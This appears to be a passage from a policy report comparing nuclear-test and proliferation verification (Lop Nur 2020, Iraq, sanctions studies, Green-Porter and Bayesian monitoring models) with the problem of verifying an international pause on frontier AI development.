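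The public evidence is too weak to show whether China conducted a test, but the accusation may rest on more than seismology. Yeaw suggested he had seen other information, but declined to tell Brumfiel whether the government had intelligence beyond the public readings. Tong Zhao, an expert on China's nuclear forces at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the claim seriously because it fits years of construction at Lop Nur.

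### "On an equal basis"

President Trump had announced a response before his government made the accusation. On 30 October 2025 he wrote that because of other countries' testing programmes he had told the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. It does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant explosions and others thought he meant missiles, and his vice-president and defense secretary did not clarify which.

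In Geneva, DiNanno explained that the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese nuclear tests. Yeaw then described what matching them would involve (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). The United States would take Russian and Chinese testing as its standard rather than return to the huge atmospheric explosions of the 1950s, and Trump would decide the timetable. Yeaw's reason was that "We're not going to remain at an intolerable disadvantage". He dismissed the CTBT as a "fig leaf" if its monitors could not detect small tests from which a state still learned something.

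China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and a "fabrication of pretexts" for renewed American testing. The timing gives the charge of pretext some support. Washington waited more than five years to accuse China publicly, and did so three months after the president had ordered a response. But the suspicion could be both useful and sincere, and the timing has innocent explanations. The State Department had been reporting suspicious activity by Russia and China since 2019, and Rodgers and Bermudez note that American detection experiments between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts reinterpret the 2020 data.

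The United States does not appear to have carried out an explosive nuclear test since Trump's order. Schneider, who supports the order, wrote in May 2026 that since 1992 America had done nothing beyond subcritical experiments, which use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the weapons, did set off an underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026, but it used chemical explosives and tracer materials to study how to detect decoupled tests. In its announcement, the agency said that the United States had "determined" that China carried out such a test in June 2020, but did not mention outside seismologists' doubts.

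So the American response has so far consisted of a threat and better sensors. This restraint may partly reflect self-interest. The United States has carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and China, by most counts, 45, so Chinese designers would probably learn more from each new explosion than American ones would. Rodgers and Bermudez oppose a return to full-scale testing for this reason. Schneider thinks it is more dangerous to let rivals keep learning from small secret tests while America does none.

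If the United States responded to the alleged Chinese test with one of the same size, other governments might be unable to confirm the American test either. China would have to decide whether to believe American statements about the size and purpose of the explosion. Each side could then cite its suspicions about the other's tests to justify more of its own.

In October 2026 CNN reported, in a story summarised by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), that the two governments had been discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites to reduce the doubt. The talks were informal and at an early stage, and mostly took place around meetings of the five permanent members of the Security Council. They covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and the two sides had also raised possible visits to test sites. Reuters could not verify the story. CNA's *US and China discuss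 reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) says China first suggested the idea, while Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) describes the Trump administration as pushing for it. Rodgers and Bermudez had proposed visits of this kind to Lop Nur, Nevada and the Russian site at Novaya Zemlya. A visit years later may not settle what happened in June 2020, but it could make the next unexplained signal easier to judge.

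### Who gained from the doubt

In 1963 doubt helped the people in both countries who wanted to go on testing, because they only had to show that someone could cheat, not that anyone had. Kennedy and Khrushchev each had some reason to want a full test ban and did not get one, although both countries kept the right to test underground.

After the Vela flash, doubt helped whoever had tested, if anyone had, and it helped Carter, who avoided having to punish Israel or explain why he would not. It damaged the credibility of the 1963 treaty and of American non-proliferation law, so the harm was shared among many countries, each of which bore little of it. The Soviet Union gained more than anyone from the uncertainty over Sverdlovsk. It kept its germ weapons for another 12 years, and the accusation did it little harm because it could plausibly deny it.

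Doubt about the Lop Nur event can serve both sides. If China tested, it obtained data and nobody can prove a violation. The United States, as the accuser, also benefits, because other governments cannot refute the charge and American advocates of testing can cite it as grounds for US tests. Washington has threatened to match the alleged test, but there is little sign that it has tried to organise sanctions, which would require convincing other countries.

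American officials also applied very different standards of proof to the two suspected tests. In 1979 a satellite built to detect nuclear explosions recorded a double flash, and acoustic data soon suggested a test too, but the White House took the view that the flash was probably not nuclear. In 2026 the public evidence was a faint signal that independent experts could not interpret, yet the State Department announced that China had conducted a nuclear test. Secret intelligence and the 47 years between the two administrations may explain part of the difference, but the identity of the suspect probably explains more. A finding of guilt in 1979 would have obliged Carter to act against a friend, whereas in 2026 it supported something Trump had already said he wanted to do.

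A government wrongly accused of a nuclear test will struggle to clear itself, because it has no explosion to produce evidence about. It can open the site to inspectors, but it then risks showing a rival what Khrushchev was afraid of showing in 1963.

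## Studies across many states: how often secret programmes were found and when sanctions worked

South Africa built six bombs in secret, and Pakistan lost most of its American aid without having tested one. Single cases like these cannot show how often secret programmes stay hidden, or how many states decided against a bomb because they feared sanctions. Several political scientists have therefore counted outcomes across all the states that took an interest in nuclear weapons. Their samples are small and their counts sometimes disagree, but the results correct some impressions that the famous cases leave.

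### Nine of ten hiders failed

*Seeking the Bomb* (2022), by the MIT political scientist Vipin Narang, examines how states have pursued nuclear weapons. Narang counts at least 29 states that made some effort, 19 that tried to build a bomb and 10 that succeeded, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*.

Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, sets out the sequence of questions Narang uses to explain a state's strategy. The first is whether the state faces an acute security threat. If it doesn't, it may develop nuclear technology but goes no further. If it does, the second question is whether a great power has formally promised to protect it. A protected state stays ready to build a bomb in case the promise fails. For an unprotected state, the third question is whether its politicians agree on wanting a bomb. If they are divided, the state also stops short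 of building one. Narang calls all three outcomes "hedging".

Only a state that gets past those questions sets out to build. If it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it sprints. If it is weaker but useful to a major power, it can build under that power's protection. Any other state has to hide.

| Strategy | What the state does | Examples | Got the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | Builds openly, as fast as it can | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India | 6 of 6 |
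| Sheltered pursuit | Builds while a major power tolerates it | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | 3 of 3 |
| Hiding | Builds in secret, for fear of attack or sanctions | South Africa, Iraq, Libya, Syria, Taiwan | 1 of 10 |
| Hedging | Keeps the option open without building | Japan, West Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil | None |

The figure for hiders comes from *Seeking The Bomb*, Switzer's (2024) review of Narang's book. South Africa was the only one of the ten hiders to finish. The first three rows add up to Narang's 19 builders, so every builder that failed was a hider.

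According to MIT, the theory correctly predicts more than 85 percent of the historical cases. Switzer thinks it is less rigorous than it looks. Its first question is about a security threat, although a threat is usually why a state wanted a bomb. The labels may also partly reflect hindsight, since it is easy to call a weak state "sheltered" once a great power has failed to stop it.

No state is known to have completed a secret nuclear weapons programme without arousing suspicion. Even South Africa was suspected. The Soviet Union exposed its Kalahari test site in 1977, and in 1981 the South African minister Pik Botha told American leaders that his country had growing nuclear "capacities".

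This count does not show that governments detect nine secret programmes in ten, because it would miss any state that tried in secret and gave up unnoticed. Some of the secret programmes that failed also did so for reasons other than being caught. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans counts 17 projects to which a country's leaders were firmly committed. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by 2013, and those took about 17 years.

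Hymans doubts that inspections caused this slowdown, because they were weak until the early 1990s. He blames political leaders who interfered with their own scientists, which was more common in the developing countries that started most of the later projects. If he is right, many states with secret programmes would have struggled even if nobody had been looking for them. Syria is better evidence that detection can stop a programme. Israel bombed its secret reactor in 2007, when, in Narang's view, the project was within weeks of completion.

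### When American estimates were wrong

Montgomery and Mount, in *Misunderestimation* (2006), examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states suspected of pursuing nuclear weapons. They found that analysts most often erred by overestimating a programme, mainly for policy reasons. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, a magazine profile of Alexander Montgomery, the estimates were too high in nine of the 16 cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery considers the pattern dangerous because it can lead to rash decisions.

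A single label for each country leaves out a lot, though. Good Authority, summarising a comparison of several countries' intelligence agencies, lists North Korea among the programmes that analysts underestimated. Both descriptions can be right, because analysts followed North Korea for decades and could have erred in different directions at different times.

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), Nicholas Miller avoids this problem by scoring individual judgements. He collected close to 200 American assessments, made from 1957 to 1966, of whether particular countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would do so, usually within ten years. Almost 80 percent of those specific enough to test were correct. The totals below are calculated from percentages in the paper's online appendix.

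| Period | Analysts expected a state to seek the bomb | Analysts expected it not to |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 14 right, 18 wrong (false alarms) | 7 right, 4 wrong (misses) |
| 1960–66 | 43 right, 8 wrong (false alarms) | 92 right, 13 wrong (misses) |

In the 1950s analysts were wrong more often than right when they predicted that a country would go nuclear. Even when they treated it as certain, they were right only 6 times out of 14. They repeatedly suspected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. By the 1960s the pattern had reversed, and they missed more cases than they wrongly predicted.

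Miller credits the improvement to learning from early mistakes. Better technology seems a weaker explanation, even though the first American spy satellites began work in 1959, just before the estimates improved. Photographs show buildings better than intentions, and the satellites were photographing China, India and Israel, among others, while the estimates that improved were mostly about American allies.

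Miller's figures are encouraging, but many of the countries in the sample were open societies friendly to the United States, such as Sweden, and predicting what their parliaments will want takes different skills from finding a buried enrichment plant.

*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compares American, British and West German intelligence on India and Argentina. It finds that analysts routinely exaggerated only when they expected an arms race. They tended to assume that a state whose rival was building a bomb would build one too. More information about a government's intentions did not by itself make the estimates more accurate. In 1969, British intelligence promised ministers at least six months' warning of a full-scale Indian test, although it added that India could prepare a mere demonstration in secret. It did not give that warning before India's 1974 explosion.

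The finding about arms races matters for matching a rival's defection, because governments that already believe they are in a race are the most likely to drop their own restraint. Their analysts would be especially prone to conclude that a rival is cheating.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, so its weapons project of the 1980s made it a secret defector. Hymans traces the project to Israel's 1981 bombing of a half-built Iraqi reactor, which he thinks Israel mistook for a threat. Saddam Hussein responded by ordering a secret effort to build a bomb, and Iraq's scientists, angry about the attack, took it up with enthusiasm.

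Other governments missed Iraq's secret nuclear project for nearly a decade. International inspectors concentrated on the sites and materials that states had declared, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) notes that Iraq exposed the limits of that approach. The IAEA and Western intelligence learned of the project only by chance, at the end of the Gulf War in 1991. By then Iraq had spent about a billion dollars on it.

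Because the project went undetected, other governments lost years in which they could have pressed Iraq or cut off its foreign suppliers. Iraq still did not get a bomb, because the project had produced no highly enriched uranium of its own. The IAEA concluded in 1997 that Iraq could have had a first bomb from its own material by 1994 at the earliest, and Hymans thinks even that date is too early. After invading Kuwait, Iraq also tried to make a single bomb from uranium that France and Russia had supplied years before, but made almost no progress.

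The shock of 1991 had more serious consequences than the project itself. American officials had underestimated Iraq once and were determined not to do so again. According to Hymans, fear of discovering the next programme too late was a key reason the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq had made only half-hearted attempts to revive its nuclear work, and the invading forces found no active weapons programme.

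Iraq had given outsiders reason for suspicion by deceiving inspectors in the past, cooperating with them poorly, and staying vague about its weapons to deter Iran. A state that complies may want to look as if it doesn't, in which case its behaviour is poor evidence of guilt. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* quotes the judgement that American intelligence could not or would not grasp that inspections "had succeeded".

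The war that followed killed nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqis. In these two cases, the false alarm did far more harm than the missed programme. That would not always be true, because a better-managed Iraqi project might have produced a bomb before anyone noticed, and a government that answers a false alarm with trade sanctions does much less damage than one that invades.

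The false alarm over Iraq may also have made accurate accusations harder to make. The Hudson Institute's *Some Thoughts on How Not to Do WMD Intelligence* describes a dispute inside the State Department in the autumn of 2003. American diplomats had already confronted North Korea in private with evidence that it was secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium. The officials responsible for judging compliance wanted to declare publicly that North Korea had been violating the NPT for years, but the department's intelligence bureau tried to slow them down.

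### Why sanctions look like failures

Sanctions have a poor record against nuclear programmes already under way, as in India and Pakistan after 1998. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that this record is misleading because it leaves out the states that never started. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws, including the Glenn Amendment, that made the American threat of sanctions credible. Governments that depended on the United States for trade or protection then had good reason not to begin. Those that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose. Because of this selection effect, the United States ended up imposing sanctions on the states they were least likely to sway.

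An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 20 governments each value a bomb at 10 points and would lose 2 points by starting a programme. Sanctions would take 15 points from the 16 governments that depend on American trade, but only 4 points from the other four, which are isolated. A government can avoid sanctions by giving up its programme as soon as somebody discovers it.

If discovery is certain, the 16 dependent governments never start, because they know they would have to give up and would lose the 2 points. The four isolated governments start anyway and continue under sanctions, because the 10 points they gain from the bomb exceed the 6 they lose in total.

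Now suppose each programme has only a 50% chance of being discovered. A dependent government can expect half of the 10 points, minus the 2 it spends, which leaves a gain of 3. All 20 governments start programmes, and the United States discovers about half of those in each group.

| | Discovery is certain | Even chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that start | 4 | 20 |
| Governments that face sanctions | 4 | 10 |
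| Governments that then give up | 0 | 8 |
| Apparent success rate of sanctions | 0% | 80% |
| Programmes that continue | 4 | 12 |

Sanctions appear useless in the first column, although the threat of them has prevented 16 programmes. They appear to work well in the second column, where three times as many programmes survive as in the first. In this example, the threat stops deterring dependent governments once the chance of discovery falls below 80 percent, so moderate doubt can undo a threat that works well when detection is certain.

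Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested the argument on data for states around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. By his count, nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. States that depended more on the United States were less likely to start one. South Korea and Taiwan both started programmes, then stopped under American pressure.

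The theory fits the timing well, but the evidence for it is indirect, because nobody can list the programmes that would have existed without the threat of sanctions. States that depended on the United States often had its protection too, which in Narang's account reduces the need for a bomb. The NPT was also gaining members in those years. Miller's claim that sanctions deterred some states is convincing, especially for South Korea and Taiwan, but it is much harder to say how many others they deterred.

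Miller (2019) later argued that governments could keep sanctions useful by lifting them promptly after a deal and by not making relief depend on unrelated disputes. A state that expects to remain under sanctions whatever it does has no reason to give up its programme.

### Evidence that governments keep to themselves

A government that has found a secret programme may keep quiet to protect its sources. It might, for example, have learned of a hidden enrichment plant by intercepting a telephone call. If it says nothing, other governments have no reason to join in sanctions. Carnegie and Carson call this the disclosure dilemma and think an international organisation can ease it.

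The government can pass its tip in confidence to the IAEA. Inspectors then ask to visit the site, take their own samples and report what they find, so the published evidence is theirs and the intercept stays secret. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2014), the arrangement suits both sides because intelligence agencies are better at finding the first hint of cheating, while inspectors can visit sites and other countries trust them more readily. Such sharing remains controversial, but it seems to have become more common, particularly during the IAEA's investigation of Iran.

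To test the idea, Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the IAEA became better at protecting secrets, its members shared more with it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to interpret, because IAEA inspections also became stricter in the same period and either change could have discouraged secret building.

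Confidential sharing also gives influence to governments with satellites and spies, because they choose which tips to pass on. After Iraq, other states might reasonably fear that a rival would use inspectors to make a weak case look credible.

Governments also stay silent for reasons other than protecting sources. Nixon kept quiet about Israel because he wanted to avoid the consequences of saying what he knew, so a confidential channel would not have changed his mind. *Improving Role of Intel*, an article in the CIA's journal, says policymakers concluded that they had no strong means of stopping the North Korean, Israeli, Indian or Pakistani programmes once these were well under way. It also criticises intelligence officers for not arguing forcefully enough for their evidence, which makes it easier for policymakers to ignore.

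### How far the figures carry over to AI

Nuclear history offers too few cases to estimate a detection rate for AI. One more successful hider would almost double the success rate, from 1 in 10 to 2 in 11. The ten hiders were also mostly weaker states that feared attack, and none was a great power. The United States and China, which any serious AI pause would have to include, look more like Narang's sprinters. The Soviet germ-weapons programme is a closer precedent for cheating by a great power, and Western governments learned its scale only after 14 years, from a defector. No one could count on the mismanagement that Hymans describes either, because the leading AI developers are highly competent.

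Nuclear programmes also lasted long enough for intelligence agencies to get many chances to find them. If an agency has the same chance of discovering a project each year, then:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^years

If we assume an agency has a 20 percent chance each year of finding a secret project, it would find a 7-year project 79 percent of the time, a 17-year project 98 percent of the time, and a six-month project only about 11 percent of the time. The agency would have more time if the state had to build a data centre, which takes longer than a training run. If the state secretly used chips it already owned, the agency would have only the length of the training run to find the project.

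By Miller's logic, the threat of sanctions would most restrain countries that rely on others for chips and export markets, and least restrain the two largest AI powers. Even a dependent country would be deterred only if it thought it was likely to be caught. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers secret AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only large physical trace and research needs relatively few chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that a hidden facility with the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult to conceal, but nobody could entirely rule one out.

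An international body could receive confidential tips about AI projects, as the IAEA does about nuclear ones, but its inspectors would have a harder job on site. Highly enriched uranium at an undeclared plant is itself strong evidence, and a laboratory can measure its enrichment level. Inspectors who found AI chips would still have to use records or the machines themselves to work out what the chips had been computing.

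## Formal models of punishment when cheating is seen only imperfectly

A government that suspected a breach of an AI pause would often have to act on ambiguous evidence, such as chips at an undeclared site. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this problem, some of them about price-fixing companies rather than states. The models show how reliable a warning has to be for the threat of punishment to deter cheating, but they can't predict what a government will do. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative and do not estimate how well anyone could monitor AI.

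### How much a warning proves

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is secretly breaking a pause. Its monitoring raises an alarm for 70 percent of states that cheat and 10 percent of states that comply, and it has now raised one for this rival.

Imagine 1,000 rivals in this position. A hundred of them cheat, and 70 of those set off the alarm. The other 900 comply, but 90 of them set it off too. Only 70 of the 160 alarms are correct, so the chance of guilt after an alarm is 44 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same answer:

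chance of guilt = (prior × detection rate) ÷ (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

The prior is the chance of cheating that the government assumed before the alarm, here 10 percent. A signal more like a nuclear test might detect 95 percent of cheats and wrongly flag only 0.1 percent of compliers. After that signal, the chance of guilt would be 99 percent.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. A system that caught 95 percent of cheats but accused 10 percent of compliant parties would leave the chance that an accused party is guilty at 51 percent. One that caught 70 percent of cheats and accused 0.1 percent of compliant parties would raise that chance to 99 percent.

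The prior matters a great deal when the signal is weak:

| Suspicion before the alarm | After the ambiguous alarm | After the test-like signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 91% |
| 10% | 44% | 99% |
| 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

Two governments can therefore reason correctly from the same ambiguous warning and still disagree about whether the suspect is guilty. Washington read the 1979 flash and the 2020 event at Lop Nur differently, and a more charitable explanation for part of that difference might be that it began with different levels of suspicion. A signal as clear as a typical nuclear test's leaves much less room for such disagreement.

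### A pause that ends at the first alarm

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a rival has cheated. Game theorists work out whether the threat of punishment would have deterred the rival by using repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice again and again.

In a simple model, two states decide each period whether to restrain themselves or race. Each gets R = 3 points per period while both restrain themselves, and P = 1 while both race. A state that cheats by racing while the other restrains itself gets T = 5. A point in the next period is worth d = 0.9 of a point now. At the end of each period, both states see the same public signal. The signal is bad with probability q if one state cheated and with probability f if neither did. Both states restrain themselves until the first bad signal, then race forever.

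Racing for ever is worth P ÷ (1 − d), or 10 points. Call the value of complying V. A state that complies gets R now, and then either keeps the pause or loses it to a false alarm:

V = R + d × [(1 − f) × V + f × P ÷ (1 − d)]

A state that cheats once gets T now, but loses the pause with probability q:

value of cheating = T + d × [(1 − q) × V + q × P ÷ (1 − d)]

Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

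T − R ≤ d × (q − f) × [V − P ÷ (1 − d)]

Solving the first equation shows that the term in square brackets, the amount a state loses when the pause ends, equals (R − P) ÷ (1 − d(1 − f)). The condition for restraint is therefore:

T − R ≤ d(q − f)(R − P) ÷ (1 − d(1 − f))

The left side is the temptation to cheat, which is 2 points here. The right side is the expected future loss from cheating, which depends on the quality of the signal.

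| Signal | q | f | Right side | Does restraint hold? | Average life of a pause if both comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-like | 0.95 | 0.001 | 16.9 | Yes | 1,000 periods |
| Ambiguous | 0.7 | 0.1 | 5.7 | Yes | 10 periods |
| Poor | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.9 | No | – |

The ambiguous signal is strong enough to deter cheating, although in the first example it was too weak to show that a suspect was probably guilty. A large enough risk of losing something it values will deter a would-be cheat, so a pause can be meaningful even when cheating isn't certain to come to light, contrary to the sceptics' claim.

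But because the signal is ambiguous, false alarms reduce what the two states could gain by cooperating by nearly half. An unbroken pause would be worth 30 points to each state and a permanent race 10, but with a 10 percent rate of false alarms, the pause is worth only 20.5.

The result also depends on the gain from cheating. If cheating alone brought 20 points more than restraint, instead of 2, both the test-like signal and a perfect one would fail, because the right side cannot exceed 18 with these payoffs. Better monitoring could then help only by catching the cheat before it had collected the full gain.

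A very large gain is plausible for AI. In the game, both states race as equals once the pause collapses, but a state that had secretly trained a much stronger model might stay ahead. Daley argues that if a lead in frontier AI could become durable and decisive, the leading state would have no incentive to join a monitoring scheme.

### Punishment that ends

An endless race is a harsh response to a possible false alarm. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, the economists Green and Porter (1984) worked out an alternative for companies in a cartel. The companies agree to produce less to keep the price high, but none can see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if somebody overproduces but also if demand is weak.

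In the model, the companies agree on a "trigger price". If the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel. A company that overproduces gains a little but makes a price war more likely, and the agreement holds if the expected loss from that added risk is at least as large as the gain from the extra sales.

The same remedy works in the game between two states. If a bad signal starts a race that lasts N periods, after which both return to restraint, the condition becomes:

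T − R ≤ d(q − f)(1 − d^N)(R − P) ÷ (1 − d + d·f·(1 − d^N))

With the ambiguous signal, a race of two periods is too short to deter cheating, but three periods are enough. The pause is then worth 26.1 points to each state instead of 20.5, and two states that comply spend about 77 percent of their time in restraint. This remedy doesn't work with the poor signal, because even a permanent race failed to deter cheating there.

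In Green and Porter's model, no company ever cheats, and all of them know it. When the price falls, they know that weak demand caused it, but they start the price war anyway, because overproducing would become safe if they let a low price pass. A government following this logic would have to resume AI development in response to an alarm it believed to be false, and then explain this to its own public. Claiming that the rival had cheated would be easier, but could make a return to restraint harder.

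The experimental evidence is not encouraging either. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested the theory with people playing as companies. Monitoring helped them collude, but permanent price wars described their behaviour better than the temporary ones the theory assumes. Returning to cooperation is also harder with AI than in a cartel. A company can cut its output again after a price war, but two states that have raced for three periods can't easily give up their new models' capabilities.

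Negotiators might instead match the punishment to the evidence, with mild penalties for weak warnings, but theory gives some reason for caution. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), a blog post, quotes the economist Pearce's account of later work on cartels, which found that punishing more often but less severely generally loses efficiency. Mild penalties have to follow weaker signals, which are worse at separating good behaviour from bad. The efficient scheme is to wait for strong evidence and then punish as severely as possible. In practice, though, a mild penalty that a government will actually impose may deter more than a severe one. In American policy towards Pakistan, presidents repeatedly found ways to avoid imposing a severe penalty.

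Green and Porter also assume that companies cannot single out a suspect, so everyone suffers in a price war. Answering defection with defection has the same drawback, because states that complied also lose the benefit of restraint. Sanctions can fall on the suspect alone, but only if governments agree on who it is.

### When each government has its own evidence

In Green and Porter's model of a cartel, every company sees the same price. Green and Porter say that companies "must all observe the realization of a common variable" to keep track of whether they are cooperating or punishing. A nuclear test usually gave governments a shared signal of this kind, but secret intelligence doesn't.

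Suppose three governments have to decide whether to impose sanctions together. Each has its own independent monitoring, which catches 70 percent of cheats and wrongly accuses 10 percent of compliers. The result depends on how many alarms they require:

| Sanctions follow if | Chance of punishing a cheat | Chance of punishing a complier |
|---|---|---|
| All three have an alarm | 34% | 0.1% |
| At least two have an alarm | 78% | 2.8% |
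| Any one has an alarm | 97% | 27% |

If each government insists on seeing the evidence for itself, two out of three cheats escape. If the governments instead share their results honestly and act when at least two agree, they catch more cheats and raise fewer false alarms than any of them could alone. In the repeated game, this rule would raise the right side of the condition from 5.7 to 10.9 and lengthen the average compliant pause from 10 periods to 36.

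Governments may not share honestly, for the reasons that Carnegie and Carson describe, and a government that wants sanctions for other purposes could invent an alarm. The calculation also assumes that the three systems make their mistakes independently. If all three governments rely on the same satellite pictures or the same defector, three alarms may provide little more evidence than one.

Private evidence also weakens the threat of retaliation between two rivals. Suppose each state privately sees a noisy signal about the other and expects the other to comply. A state that gets an alarm will conclude that it is probably false. It also knows that its rival hasn't seen the alarm and will keep complying. If it starts racing, it may set off the rival's alarm and end a pause that is still working, so it does better to ignore the warning. But a rival that expects this can cheat safely. A public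 signal removes the problem, because after an alarm each state expects the other to race in the next period and has no reason to hold back alone.

Cooperation under private signals is difficult but possible. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) shows that two companies can keep to the cartel's output with a slightly modified version of the permanent threat, even if each sees only its own noisy price. This works only if the range of possible signals is not too wide. Governments interpreting fragmentary intelligence about each other's data centres would probably not meet that condition.

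Punishment also works better when only a few states have to coordinate it. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) discusses a model by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman in which the United States and the Soviet Union enforced nuclear non-proliferation together, partly to share the burden and partly so that neither could exploit the other. The United States and China could in principle enforce AI restrictions on smaller powers in the same way, but nobody could enforce such restrictions on the two of them.

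### Acting before there is proof

A government can also attack a rival's programme before it succeeds. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, modelled when a state would start such a preventive war. In their model, peace prevails if rivals can see a state investing in weapons, because the threat of attack deters the investment. If a state can hide the investment, it may hope to present its rivals with a finished weapon. The rivals know this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

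A simple calculation shows why a government might do so. Suppose an attack loses the government 30 points whether or not the target is guilty, but prevents a loss of 100 points if the target is guilty. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of guilt exceeds 30 percent. After the ambiguous alarm in the first example, that chance was 44 percent, so the government would attack even though the target was more likely innocent than guilty.

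Strong threats don't remove this danger. If fear of attack deters most states from cheating, the prior probability of cheating falls and each alarm becomes weaker evidence of guilt. With a prior of 1 percent, the chance of guilt after an alarm is only 7 percent, too low to make an attack worthwhile. But once states realise that nobody will attack over an alarm, cheating becomes attractive again. The result can be an equilibrium in which a few states cheat and a few innocent ones are attacked, as Iraq was in 2003.

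The calculation leaves out retaliation, which would make an attack on a major AI power far more damaging to the attacker. If the government would lose 80 points by attacking, rather than 30, it would need to be more than 80 percent sure. It would lose far fewer points by resuming its own AI development, so it would need much less evidence to do that.

### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Better inspections can reduce doubt, but *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) describes conditions in which inspections make matters worse. In its model, a weak state decides whether to spend money trying to build advanced weapons, then whether to admit inspectors. A strong state decides whether to attack it. The inspectors never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, so the result doesn't depend on poor inspections.

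The strong state's leader may be a dove, who never wants to attack, a hawk, who attacks whether or not the weak state is armed, or an opportunist, who attacks an unarmed state but can be deterred by weapons. If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed state is exposed to the opportunist and has a strong reason to arm. If the weak state can refuse inspections, the opportunist has to worry that it might be armed. This "deterrence by doubt" protects the weak state even when it has no weapons, so it has less reason to buy them.

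In the model, even a state that has weapons may keep quiet about them, because revealing them could lead the strong state to attack. There is a small chance that the armed state's leader would share weapons with terrorists, and the strong state could fear that it is dealing with such a leader.

Hawks and doves both prefer ambiguity, since information about the weak state's weapons would not change what they do and inspections would only encourage it to arm. This resembles the American position on Israel after 1969, when the United States did not want to act on what inspectors might find and stopped visiting Dimona. Only the opportunist may want inspections, because it can attack if they show that the weak state is unarmed. Ambiguity can also hurt an armed weak state, because some opportunists will gamble that it is unarmed and attack when it could have deterred them by revealing its weapons.

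The model supports tolerating doubt when the weak state's main motive is fear. It applies less well to a government that wants an advanced AI model to sell, to speed up research or to overtake a rival, since it can't get those benefits by pretending to have one.

### Inspections that expose other secrets

A state that complies with a treaty may still have other things to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state complies, but not so much that the other side would do better by using the information to attack or outbuild it. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the states cannot reach a deal.

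In their model, one state can secretly invest in arms, and the other may detect the investment. If the investment succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and the other state detects an unsuccessful one with probability τ, then:

chance that cheating comes to light = λ + τ(1 − λ)

The first term reflects Coe and Vaynman's assumption that a successful effort immediately becomes common knowledge. They reason that a newly armed state has a strong incentive to reveal its power and bargain with it. Nuclear tests often served that purpose, but a state with a secret AI model might prefer to use it quietly. If λ is 20 percent and τ is 30 percent, cheating is discovered 44 percent of the time under their assumption. If a success is no easier to detect than a failure, the figure drops to 30 percent.

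They also leave out false alarms, but note that a modest number would not change the qualitative results and that more would make a deal harder to sustain.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible when transparency doesn't conflict with security, however great the temptation to cheat. In the repeated game, a deal could not survive a gain of 20 from cheating, even with a perfect signal. The results differ because Coe and Vaynman assume that perfect monitoring reveals cheating at once, so the other state can respond as quickly as it would have without a deal, while the cheat in the repeated game keeps a full period's gain first. An AI pause could come closer to Coe and Vaynman's case if monitors could detect a forbidden training run in its first weeks.

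The history of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 fits their argument well. The missiles it banned were mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments thought the arrangement was good enough.

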